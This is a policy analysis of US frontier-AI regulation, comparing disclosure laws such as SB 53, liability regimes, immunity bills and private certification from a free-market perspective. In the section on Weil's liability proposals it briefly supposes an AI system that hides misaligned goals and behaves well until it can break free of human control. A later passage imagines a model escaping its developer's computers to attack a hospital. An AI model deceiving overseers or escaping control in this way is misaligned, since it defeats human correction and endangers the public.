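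The Reason Foundation's main worry about SB 53 is that companies will file reports from which nobody learns anything. It complained that large developers must file summaries of their internal risk assessments every quarter, even when nothing has changed, and feared "bureaucratic sludge". The complaint about timing is overstated, because a developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the state in writing. The worry about empty content is harder to dismiss, because the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information about incidents, starting in January 2027. With so few companies under the law, officials may have to remove most of the detail to keep them anonymous.

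Outsiders can still compare the published frameworks and release reports between companies and from year to year. A legislator could learn from them, for instance, that only one developer lets outside evaluators test its models before release. Safety advocates separately object that even an informative report may do nothing to reduce the risk it describes.

### Repeal

Legislators should find a disclosure law easier to remove than a licensing law, because it has no group like licence holders to defend it. Some evidence suggests they can at least narrow one. Utah passed an AI law with limited disclosure duties in March 2024 and reduced some of those duties the next year under pressure from technology companies, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. The same article says that California, New York and Colorado also weakened some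 of their new AI requirements.

In these cases legislators loosened rules but did not fully repeal them. Large developers may also have a reason to defend SB 53, because a company that already publishes its framework gives up little and is assured that its rivals must publish too. SB 53's disclosure duties have no expiry date, though a free-market drafter could easily have added one.

Even if disclosure laws are easy to repeal in principle, repeal may be the least likely outcome, because there is also pressure to go beyond them. In October 2026, thirteen months after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic told him that California should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). Analysts who fear a ratchet expect disclosure laws to lead to requests like this one.

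### Compelled speech

A company under SB 53 may build what it likes but may not keep quiet about it. In American law, a government that forces a company to publish information is regulating its speech, so the First Amendment applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might use:

- Strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Few laws survive.
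- Intermediate scrutiny, for commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- *Zauderer* review, named after a Supreme Court case. The disclosure must be factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive.

The choice of test can decide the case. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a state law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content such as hate speech and misinformation. The lower court had upheld the law under *Zauderer*, but the appeals judges applied strict scrutiny because the reports forced companies to address politically charged topics. The judges suggested that a state could still require companies to publish their existing moderation policies.

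Elon Musk's company xAI is now challenging California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data covering twelve topics. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because, in a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), they help the public decide whether to use xAI's model. But he chose intermediate scrutiny over the gentler *Zauderer* test and warned that xAI might still win later. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November. It had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

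xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California replies that the company hasn't identified a single trade secret it would have to publish. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. Free-speech groups don't all side with the company: the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief it filed in the case, arguing that the public needs to know more about how companies build these systems.

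SB 53 could be harder to defend than AB 2013, because a summary of catastrophic risk involves judgement about disputed science, while a list of datasets is mostly fact. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a child-safety law that required online companies to "opine on" risks to children, and courts have struck down compulsory cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. But SB 53 doesn't tell companies what to conclude, so a developer that thinks the risk is negligible can publish that opinion. A safety framework also looks much like the existing policies that the judges in *X Corp.* were willing to let states demand.

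The objection matters for the ranking even if California wins. An analyst who treats forced speech as a serious restriction has a reason to place liability below disclosure, since a company can take reasonable care without publishing anything.

### Dean Ball's draft act

Ball (2025) wrote a federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, that comes close to turning the free-market ranking into law. In its opening section, he calls the tort tradition "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to a fast-changing technology. The bill requires disclosure, pauses some state rules for three years, and keeps the common law, under which people already sue over harm.

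Developers with at least 25 million monthly users in the United States would have to publish a "model spec" if minors might foreseeably use their products, as would anyone who makes a language model mainly for children. The spec would describe how the model should behave and which instructions take priority when they conflict. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years would have to publish a safety framework. Ball's spending test would exempt a company that trained one large model cheaply, but SB 53's computing threshold would cover it.

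The draft is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. The framework would have to include criteria for stopping training or release, and Ball's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks whether or not a human directs them. But the draft has no whistleblower protection, no fixed deadline for reporting incidents to government and no express duty to follow the framework. The Federal Trade Commission, which would enforce the bill, might still treat a broken public promise as deception. It could also write Commerce Department guidance on testing and safeguards into its own rules, which would give officials more influence over the content than the term "light-touch" implies.

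Ball changed very little about liability. A court would consider how the developer had distributed the model and who controlled it when the harm occurred. It could take into account that one company ran its model on its own servers and could have cut off an attacker, or that another had published its model for anyone to download and could no longer switch it off. Neither fact would create a presumption for or against the developer, and the burden of proof would stay where it is. The draft therefore uses both disclosure and liability without indicating which is milder.

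The three-year pause would stop states from imposing new duties on how developers build, test or release models in only four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. The list omits catastrophic risk. As worded, the draft would stop a state from requiring a safety report but would not expressly stop it from requiring a licence to release a dangerous model. The free-market ranking would recommend the reverse, so a drafter who wanted to follow it would have to add licensing to the list. The pause on state rules would end after three years, but the new federal disclosure duties would continue until Congress repealed them.

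Later federal proposals have a similar structure. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a June 2026 draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that paired transparency duties with a three-year limit on state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act uses the same spending test as Ball, but would require large developers to register, in addition to its audit requirements. The bills before Congress call for more regulation than Ball's starting point.

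### Analysts who want less than a mandate

Several free-market analysts prefer voluntary disclosure, or would accept a federal mandate only if it replaced the state ones. Juan Londoño, a technology policy analyst at the Cato Institute, took such a position in October and November 2026. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he welcomed the voluntary accord that leading developers signed at the White House as "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though he thought it left questions about frontier AI unanswered. Voluntary commitments avoid the compelled-speech problem, but companies can withdraw them.

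Londoño's main condition for legislation is preemption. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), a response to a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, he argued that a federal law could help both consumers and industry if it displaced the patchwork of state laws. After the November elections, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), he expected room for a moderate law because members of the new Congress wanted heavy regulation, but any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers a light touch. He had already written in a newspaper column that a light touch doesn't mean doing nothing.

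Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warned that few clear limits apply to the government's power to punish AI companies, and that this puts protected expression at risk. The usual ranking ignores this concern. A disclosure law with small fines is less mild than it looks if officials who dislike a company's published views can retaliate by other means, because the company must publish more for them to react to.

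The R Street Institute has been more hostile. In *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, a columnist there says government should regulate AI "as little as possible". The column objects that SB 53 could expose trade secrets, impose heavy compliance costs and punish faulty paperwork rather than harm. ChatGPT largely wrote the two opening paragraphs that make these criticisms, as the columnist revealed before endorsing them, and the column gives no figures to support them. He himself argues that a constant threat of new laws makes it hard for an industry to thrive. In comments to Congress, the R Street Institute endorsed a House committee chairman's call for both federal and state lawmakers to avoid "duplicative and burdensome new regulations".

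But even the columnist didn't reject every disclosure rule. He described most of California's new AI laws as manageable, and said "That's fine" about one that mainly makes chatbot operators tell children they are talking to a machine. Operators can do that in a sentence, and users can act on it at once, while SB 53 requires long documents about disasters that may never happen. His complaint that laws like SB 53 punish paperwork instead of harm is, in effect, an argument for liability.

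## Where liability belongs in the ranking

Many free-market analysts regard liability as mild because a court acts only after an injury and lets the firm choose its own precautions. The Institute for Justice's pyramid ranks lawsuits as less restrictive than inspections or licences. But free-market writers have reason to resist new liability rules for AI, since a developer can't predict what a jury will award after a disaster and the total may have no upper limit. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, the office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, blamed a "patchwork of state-by-state liability standards" for discouraging investment in AI tools for professionals.

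The two views mostly concern different laws. A disclosure law normally leaves existing tort law in place, so a company must both take reasonable care and publish its safety framework. Existing tort law alone is therefore milder than tort law plus disclosure, however much weight an analyst gives to timing or discretion. New liability could be milder or stricter than disclosure, depending on what the legislature adds.

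### Four kinds of liability

Negligence law already applies to frontier developers. In mid-2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence, product liability and public nuisance, among other claims, according to the law firm MBHB's *AI News Roundup*. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that the family of a school shooting victim has also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT advised the shooter on using a firearm and on when to attack. Florida relied on legal claims that long predate chatbots, and analysts who call liability mild usually mean this kind of law.

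A codified duty of care is a statutory requirement to take reasonable care, usually with an official to enforce it. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted one, along with a power to block unsafe models. Such a duty may require the same conduct that courts already expect, but the state can sue without waiting for a victim to do so, and the statute can add penalties to compensation.

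Courts generally impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, only on activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, according to Steven Shavell's *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2024). Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, agrees that the activity should be dangerous but rejects the requirement that it be uncommon, because this exempts common activities such as hunting and construction no matter how dangerous they are. Frontier AI is hard to classify under this test because only a few companies train the models but many people use them. The answer could depend on whether a judge treats training or use as the activity.

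Punitive damages come on top of compensation and are meant to punish or deter. American courts usually reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct.

Some of these liability rules have a clear order. Strict liability is at least as restrictive as negligence because it makes a company pay whether or not it was at fault, and punitive damages make either one harsher.

| Rule | What the company pays for | Place on the scale |
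|---|---|---|
| Existing negligence law | Harm from its own carelessness | Below a new disclosure mandate |
| Codified duty of care | Carelessness, often with penalties to the state | Above existing negligence law; against disclosure, it depends on the penalties |
| Strict liability | Harm that a court traces to the model, whether or not the company was careful | Above negligence; above disclosure for most companies with a lot to lose |
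| Punitive damages | More than the harm | Above whichever rule they supplement |

### When lawsuits work better than rules

A mild rule may fail to prevent the harm, and Ross's version of the free-market test requires an option that protects people well enough. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a law journal in 1984), Shavell offered four conditions for choosing between liability and regulation.

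One condition is whether the firm or the government knows more about the risk. If the firm knows more, liability has the advantage, because the firm can pick the cheapest effective precaution while a regulator might require the wrong one. This mostly favours liability for AI, since developers build the models and see the test results first. Government may still know more about particular dangers, such as how a hostile state makes weapons.

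For liability to work, the firm must also be able to pay for the harm it might cause, since it has little reason to worry about damage beyond its assets. Frontier AI meets this condition poorly, because the accidents legislators worry about could bankrupt almost any firm.

The likelihood of a lawsuit also affects how careful developers are. A gang that attacks a hospital may have used several AI models and kept no records, so the hospital might never learn which developer to sue. If a developer expects to escape half the lawsuits it deserves, liability gives it only half the incentive to be careful.

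Shavell's fourth condition is administrative cost. It usually favours liability, because courts spend money mainly after an accident, while a regulator has to check every firm whether or not anything goes wrong. But the advantage is small when a law covers as few companies as SB 53 does. A lawsuit over a catastrophe could also be expensive, with thousands of victims and years of argument about causes.

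Shavell concluded that society should leave the typical accident mainly to liability and directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. Frontier AI has features of both. Its developers know the most about it, as with an ordinary accident, but the largest harms could exceed what they can pay, as with a toxic spill. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) analyzes such mixed cases mathematically. In the model, regulation falls short because officials lack knowledge, and liability falls short because some injurers escape suit or can't pay, so using both is often better than relying on either alone. An analyst who works up the ranking and stops at the first acceptable rule can miss that combination.

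### A firm that can't pay

Suppose an AI model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm, and that a $30 million precaution would halve that chance. The developer has $20 billion in assets and would have to pay for any harm up to that amount.

| Each year | Society | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | $100 million | $20 million |
| Expected loss with it | $50 million | $10 million |
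| Saving | $50 million | $10 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $30 million | $30 million |
| Net result | $20 million gain | $20 million loss |

Society would gain more from the precaution than it costs, but a developer that considers only its own costs won't take it, because the precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $60 billion in assets.

The table assumes strict liability. Negligence does slightly better in this case if a court would treat the precaution as part of reasonable care, because a developer that bought the precaution would then owe nothing and save the full $20 million. The break-even point would fall to $30 billion in assets, which is still more than this developer has.

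Uncertainty about lawsuits makes the problem worse. If victims had an even chance of winning a strict liability case, a developer that could pay the whole $100 billion would save just $25 million, so it would also refuse.

Even the largest companies might be unable to pay for the harm from a catastrophe. Transformer reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was set to raise money at a valuation of $900 billion. But a valuation isn't cash, and a company whose model had just caused a catastrophe might lose most of its value before any victim collected. If a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages for a pandemic that killed a million people would be $10 trillion, far more than the full valuation.

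### Weil's case for stronger liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants liability to be the main instrument of AI governance. The scholars Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung had argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He argued that liability directly addresses the core problem of developers creating risks for other people.

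In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies two defects in current American law: victims have to prove negligence, and courts rarely have the power to award punitive damages. The first matters because, if nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe, every developer could take reasonable care by following the best available practice and still release something dangerous. Strict liability would make a developer account for the remaining risk, which could lead it to postpone a release or pay for safety research.

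Strict liability alone doesn't change the $20 billion developer's decision. Weil accepts this, writing in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. Weil proposes charging the developer earlier, after a smaller accident it can afford to pay for.

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an essay by Weil, gives an example of a near miss. An AI system does some harm that reveals its goals differ from its users', so somebody can reprogram it or shut it down. A more calculating system might have behaved well until it had a chance to break free of human control. Ordinary damages would cover only the harm that occurred, so Weil would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked.

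In the earlier example, the developer could not pay $80 billion of the $100 billion in harm. At a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, that leaves other people with an expected loss of $80 million a year. Suppose the same danger also has a 1 in 50 chance each year of causing a near miss. If a court charged the developer $4 billion in punitive damages for a near miss, its expected payment would be $80 million a year (0.02 × $4 billion). A precaution that halved both risks would save the developer $40 million a year in punitive damages and $10 million in ordinary ones. That equals the $50 million a year it would save society, so the developer would buy the precaution.

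This works only if preventing near misses also prevents catastrophes. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that companies could have strong incentives to eliminate warning signs while doing little about the larger danger. In the example, a $1 million fix that halved only the near misses would save the developer $40 million. Weil answered that the award should depend heavily on how much preventing that kind of small accident also reduces the large risk. This is sensible, but a court would need an estimate that AI researchers might struggle to give.

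Weil conceded two further limits of liability in a piece for the Institute for Law and AI. Some catastrophes may come without any near miss, so there would be nothing to sue over beforehand. Liability also can't make a leading company pay for spurring its rivals to race to catch up.

The version of the plan that Weil was due to present at Harvard (2026) includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurance can help when a developer can't pay damages itself. An insurer that covered the whole $100 billion would charge at least $100 million a year, and could charge about $50 million less once the developer had taken the precaution. But few insurers, if any, could pay $100 billion themselves.

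### Free-market objections

The objection about unpredictable awards is much stronger against Weil's punitive damages than against ordinary negligence. Under Weil's plan, a jury would have to value the injury, as in an ordinary case, and also estimate the probability and size of a disaster that never happened. Informed people disagree about the risks of AI by more than a factor of ten. If the jury in the example put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the same formula would produce an award of $40 billion, twice what the developer owns.

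Constitutional limits on punitive damages are also an obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. A $4 billion award for a near miss that did $10 million in damage would be 400 times the compensation.

Another objection is that AI developers don't receive all the benefits of their products. If a model helps a university find a new drug, the patients gain far more than the developer earned in fees. A developer that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may withhold a model that would do more good than harm. Defenders of strict liability can reply that the same is true of many other useful businesses, which usually still have to pay for the damage they cause. Subsidies could also reward the benefits directly. Still, the objection gives free-market analysts a reason to prefer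 negligence, under which a careful developer pays nothing.

A rule that developers must have insurance before they release a model belongs near the licensing end of the scale, even though its supporters describe it as liability. If no insurer will offer cover, the insurers have in effect refused permission. The decision is at least a private one, and a developer turned down by one insurer can try another.

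### SB 1047

The California Legislature's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows how far a codified duty of care can depart from ordinary negligence. It would initially have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing to train, along with some expensive modified versions. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

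The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, pointed out that reasonable care is already the default standard in common law. Under the bill, courts applying that standard would consider the quality of the company's safety protocol, whether the company had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a company that followed a good protocol could still lose in court.

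The bill's enforcement powers were much stronger than those of ordinary negligence law. The attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that took $500 million of computing to train, the maximum penalties would be $50 million and then $150 million. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation. The attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages and a court order to stop the conduct.

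In some cases, the state could have acted before any harm occurred. The penalties also applied to violations that posed an imminent threat to public safety, and a separate provision prohibited the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was not licensing, because no official had to approve a model in advance. But a developer would have had to judge what a court might later call unreasonable, which made the bill considerably more restrictive than a disclosure mandate.

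Two provisions addressed companies that try to avoid paying. The first barred developers from using contracts to shift their liability onto customers. The second let a court make related companies pay if their corporate group had unreasonably arranged its structure to limit liability and this would prevent the state from collecting. Neither provision would have helped if the whole group had too little money to pay.

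Newsom vetoed the bill, but in a passage the California State Assembly quotes, he agreed with its author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His reasoning counts against relying only on liability after harm occurs, even though he rejected this bill's attempt to go further.

### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, from Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would create a federal right to sue AI developers. It has no computing threshold and defines AI broadly enough to include a small company's prediction software. Harm includes financial and reputational injury as well as physical injury and damage to property. People could sue on four grounds:

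- Careless design. The claimant normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.
- Inadequate warnings. The developer must have known about the risk or have been in a position to foresee it.
- A broken promise. The product failed to match what the developer had expressly said about it.
- A defective product. The developer is strictly liable if the product was unreasonably dangerous in a foreseeable use or misuse, even if it took "all possible care".

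The strict liability in this bill is narrower than Weil's, because a claimant still has to prove a defect. A hospital that sued after an AI-assisted attack would have to prove that producing attack code on request was a defect in the model, and that the defect caused the loss. Foreseeable misuse by the attackers wouldn't automatically excuse the developer.

The bill also partly addresses the problem of a developer that can't pay. If a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the claimant can recover from the deployer, the person or business that operated the AI system. This gives businesses a reason to avoid suppliers that couldn't pay for the harm they cause. It could also make a small clinic liable for a model it couldn't inspect.

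Under the bill, following safety regulations would help a developer's defence but wouldn't guarantee success, while breaking one would make the product legally defective with respect to the risk the regulation addressed. If a court regarded a disclosure law as a safety statute, a missing safety report might help a claimant win damages. States could keep stronger protections, so the bill would not remove the patchwork Lummis complained about.

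The unpredictability objection is especially strong against the bill's treatment of past conduct. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says the bill would apply to lawsuits filed after enactment even if the harm had already happened. Developers could not have taken precautions against a rule that didn't exist yet.

Congress has done little with the bill. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as sponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, but in June PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* still showed the bill in the Judiciary Committee, where the Senate had sent it on introduction. In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed another liability bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Such a bill might help a hospital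 that had never been the developer's customer.

### Disclosure in exchange for immunity

Lummis's own Senate bill, the *RISE Act of 2025*, goes in the opposite direction. It would make a developer immune from lawsuits over an AI product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card describing the product's training data, test results and limitations, and a model specification containing the instructions that shape its behaviour. The developer would also have to tell professionals how the product is known to fail.

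These disclosure terms are demanding. The specification includes hidden system prompts and the guidance given to people who rate the model's answers during training. A developer could remove only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each deletion in writing. It would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. If it missed the deadline and the delay caused harm, it would lose its immunity. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

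The bill was supposed to take effect on 1 December 2025, but PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* still listed it in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026.

Illinois considered a much broader exchange for frontier AI in its General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444. The bill would have protected developers from liability for critical harms, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would have qualified if it hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a transparency report.

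Even the publication requirements didn't apply if the developer foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated. The protection also had a strange threshold, because victims could sue a careless developer for negligence if its model seriously injured 99 people, but the developer could be immune if it injured 100.

OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that recklessness was an unusually low standard for highly dangerous activities, for which liability typically doesn't depend on fault.

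OpenAI changed its position in May. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company didn't support the liability protection and hadn't addressed it when testifying for the bill, Transformer reported. The sponsor had described the bill as OpenAI's initiative, so this explanation is hard to accept in full. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate returned the bill to its Assignments Committee on 22 May without a recorded vote.

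An optional safe harbour can only ease the restrictions on developers, because a company that dislikes the conditions can decline them and keep its existing legal position. By that measure, both bills are milder than SB 53, which makes publication mandatory and offers no immunity in return.

But many arguments for light regulation assume that courts will deal with the harm it fails to prevent. Thierer wants to use general laws against harmful uses after they occur, and Ball's draft keeps the common law for the same purpose. SB 3444 would have removed ordinary negligence claims for the largest accidents, where a developer's incentives are already weakest. In the earlier example, the $20 billion developer would have had almost no financial reason to take the precaution unless skipping it counted as reckless. An analyst who supports disclosure because victims can still sue has a strong reason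 to oppose such a bill. So does a libertarian who sees lawsuits as the way people defend their property, since the immunity would take away that remedy.

The RISE Act leaves more of the liability backstop in place than SB 3444 does. A patient harmed by an AI error can still sue a careless doctor, who often has malpractice insurance and would have the developer's account of the product's weaknesses. If the doctor is not at fault, though, the patient could go without compensation. Under SB 3444, the only remaining defendant after a biological attack might be a terrorist with no assets.

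Legislators could grant a presumption of reasonable care to developers that publish a good framework and follow it. This protection would be weaker than immunity because victims could overcome it with evidence. Developers would gain some predictability but still face the threat of lawsuits. Other proposals offer liability protection in return for private certification.

Illinois enacted SB 315 instead. Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* notes that individuals have no right to sue under that law either. But SB 315 doesn't contain SB 3444's bargain, so victims in Illinois can still try an ordinary negligence claim.

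## Standards and outside audits

Standards and outside audits, like those in Illinois's SB 315, fall between disclosure and licensing on the free-market scale. The approaches on this scale differ mainly in who decides how safe a model has to be and who decides whether the company has met that level. Under a pure disclosure law, the company decides both.

### How each step moves the judgement

| Instrument | Who decides what is safe enough | Who checks |
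|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | The company, which can ignore the standard | The company |
| Compliance audit | The company, in its own framework | An outside auditor |
| Adequacy audit | An outside auditor, within any government rules | The same auditor |
| Performance standard | Whoever writes the standard | Officials or a court |
| Design standard | Whoever writes the standard, who also picks the method | Officials or a court |

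A voluntary standard leaves companies free to make their own choices. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, could publish advice on protecting model weights from theft, and a developer that disliked the advice could keep its existing practices.

In a compliance audit, the auditor decides only the factual question of whether the company kept its promises. In an adequacy audit, the auditor can also conclude that the promises were too weak. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the two jobs to marking an essay. A professor can quickly see whether a student answered the question, but has to work to judge whether the argument is sound.

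A performance standard requires someone to choose a test. In the earlier example, a model must refuse 99% of requests for working attack code. If the test has 100 requests, a model whose true refusal rate is 98% will pass about 40% of the time by luck. With 1,000 requests, it will pass about 1% of the time. Even a model that does refuse 99% of requests may offer little protection. An attacker who tries 100 different requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, if the attempts are independent.

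A design standard can have unintended effects. Dean Ball notes that developers who publish their models' weights often can't monitor how people use them. A rule that required every developer to monitor its users would therefore come close to a ban on publishing weights.

Some of these steps are clearly milder than others. A compliance audit is milder than an adequacy audit that includes it, and a performance standard is milder than a rule that requires the same result and also dictates the method. Ranking adequacy audits against performance standards depends on whether predictability or flexibility matters more. A company can run a published test itself to see whether it passes, while an auditor's opinion is harder to predict. But an auditor can accept an unusual safeguard that works but might not pass a fixed test.

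### Ball's proposal of April 2025

Ball designed a system in which private bodies would write the standards and do the checking. He set it out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), when he was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes this kind of body under the name "independent verification organisation". The plan works as follows:

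1. A legislature sets up a commission that licenses private certifiers. Applicants must have technical and legal competence and be independent of the AI industry.
2. Each certifier publishes its own technical standards for safety and security. A developer may choose a certifier or stay out of the system altogether.
3. The certifier audits each developer that joins once a year.
4. A certified developer gains a safe harbour from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
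5. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifier withdraws the certificate because the developer broke the standards.
6. The commission reviews each certifier periodically, and can revoke the licence of one that ignores its clients' violations.

Developers would join to get the safe harbour. Ball compared AI to the telephone network, whose owners aren't liable when a caller defrauds someone. If criminals used a certified model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not sue the developer for ordinary carelessness. It could still sue if the model had escaped from the developer's computers and attacked the hospital on its own.

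Ball offered legislators some softer versions. For example, the full protection might apply only to harm below $500 million. Above that, the developer would get either no protection or a presumption of reasonable care that victims could rebut with evidence. This would avoid the upside-down threshold in Illinois's SB 3444.

He preferred private certifiers to a government regulator partly because of lobbying. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies may all lose business to AI, and a central regulator would give them one place to ask for rules that protect their jobs. He also doubted that an agency would have the money and equipment it needed. He argued that Congress had underfunded the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, even though both parties often supported its work. Lobbyists could also target the commission in his plan, so he would let it license and investigate certifiers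 but not give it broad power to write rules.

The idea of competing private regulators came largely from a 2023 paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The idea appeals to free-market analysts because it treats regulation as a service that several firms can offer at different prices. Ball's version is also milder for developers than a disclosure mandate because joining is voluntary, even though the audits could be far more demanding than anything in California's SB 53.

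### The version of June 2026

Ball returned to the plan in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, shortly before he started work at OpenAI. He now wanted Congress to turn the state disclosure laws into federal law and add government-licensed auditors. The auditors would check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks and examine how those companies control the use of AI to build better AI, which happens internally and may never involve a public release.

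The audits would cover the company, not each model. Ball gave several reasons:

- Developers produce many models and change them often. In future a model might change every hour, or be different for each user, and a rule written for fixed models might accidentally outlaw this.
- Thresholds based on computing power go out of date.
- Some of the danger comes from models that a company uses internally, and from decisions its managers make about them.

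Ball had already argued in 2025 for regulating companies, so the bigger change is to the audit itself. The certifier wrote the standard in the first version, but in the second the developer writes it and the auditor checks compliance, at least for the first few years. This returns a good deal of judgement to the company. Ball hoped that auditors who worked inside several companies would learn which practices were best, and that either they or a government agency might eventually write a common standard.

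He also became more flexible about whether certification should be compulsory. Government could require the largest developers to hold a certificate, or reward those that held one with a safe harbour or government contracts.

### Objections to private certifiers

Developers choose and pay their certifiers, so certifiers may compete by being lenient. In 2025, Ball proposed making it risky for developers to choose a lenient certifier. If companies A and B both pick the laxest certifier and one of B's models causes a disaster, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and both companies then lose their safe harbour. A therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

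This would probably have some effect, but Ball himself called it a blunt instrument, and it depends on officials being willing to use it. If one certifier served most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose all those developers to lawsuits at once. Certifiers would also have few clients. With six developers and three certifiers, each certifier would average two clients, and one that refused to certify a client could lose half its income.

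More certifiers would make it harder for any one of them to block a safe company, but easier for an unsafe company to get approved. Suppose three certifiers decide independently, and each wrongly rejects a safe company 10% of the time. The chance that all three reject it is 1 in 1,000. But if each also wrongly approves an unsafe company 10% of the time, an unsafe company that applies to all three has a 27% chance of being approved by at least one. Legislators could reduce this problem by making companies disclose earlier refusals.

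Free-market analysts have more reason to worry that an optional system will become compulsory in practice. In 2025 Ball described the opt-in as a market test in which companies would choose between certification and ordinary tort law. By June 2026 he expected that an uncertified developer would struggle to buy insurance and that few large corporations would use its models. He presented this as an advantage, because losing a certificate would then harm the developer even if no law required one. His argument is reasonable if customers and insurers are deciding for themselves, but in making it he gives up much of his original claim that developers could freely stay out.

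Government can also pressure developers directly. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported that a White House body called the SI Force had set a 31 December deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. Congress had not passed an audit law at that point.

The last objection is that nobody yet knows what a good standard contains. Ball accepted this but replied that the developers' own frameworks are the best starting point, that people will improve them only through experience with real users, and that there is little time to wait for something better. His argument is a fair reason to start with compliance audits, but not to rely on them for safety.

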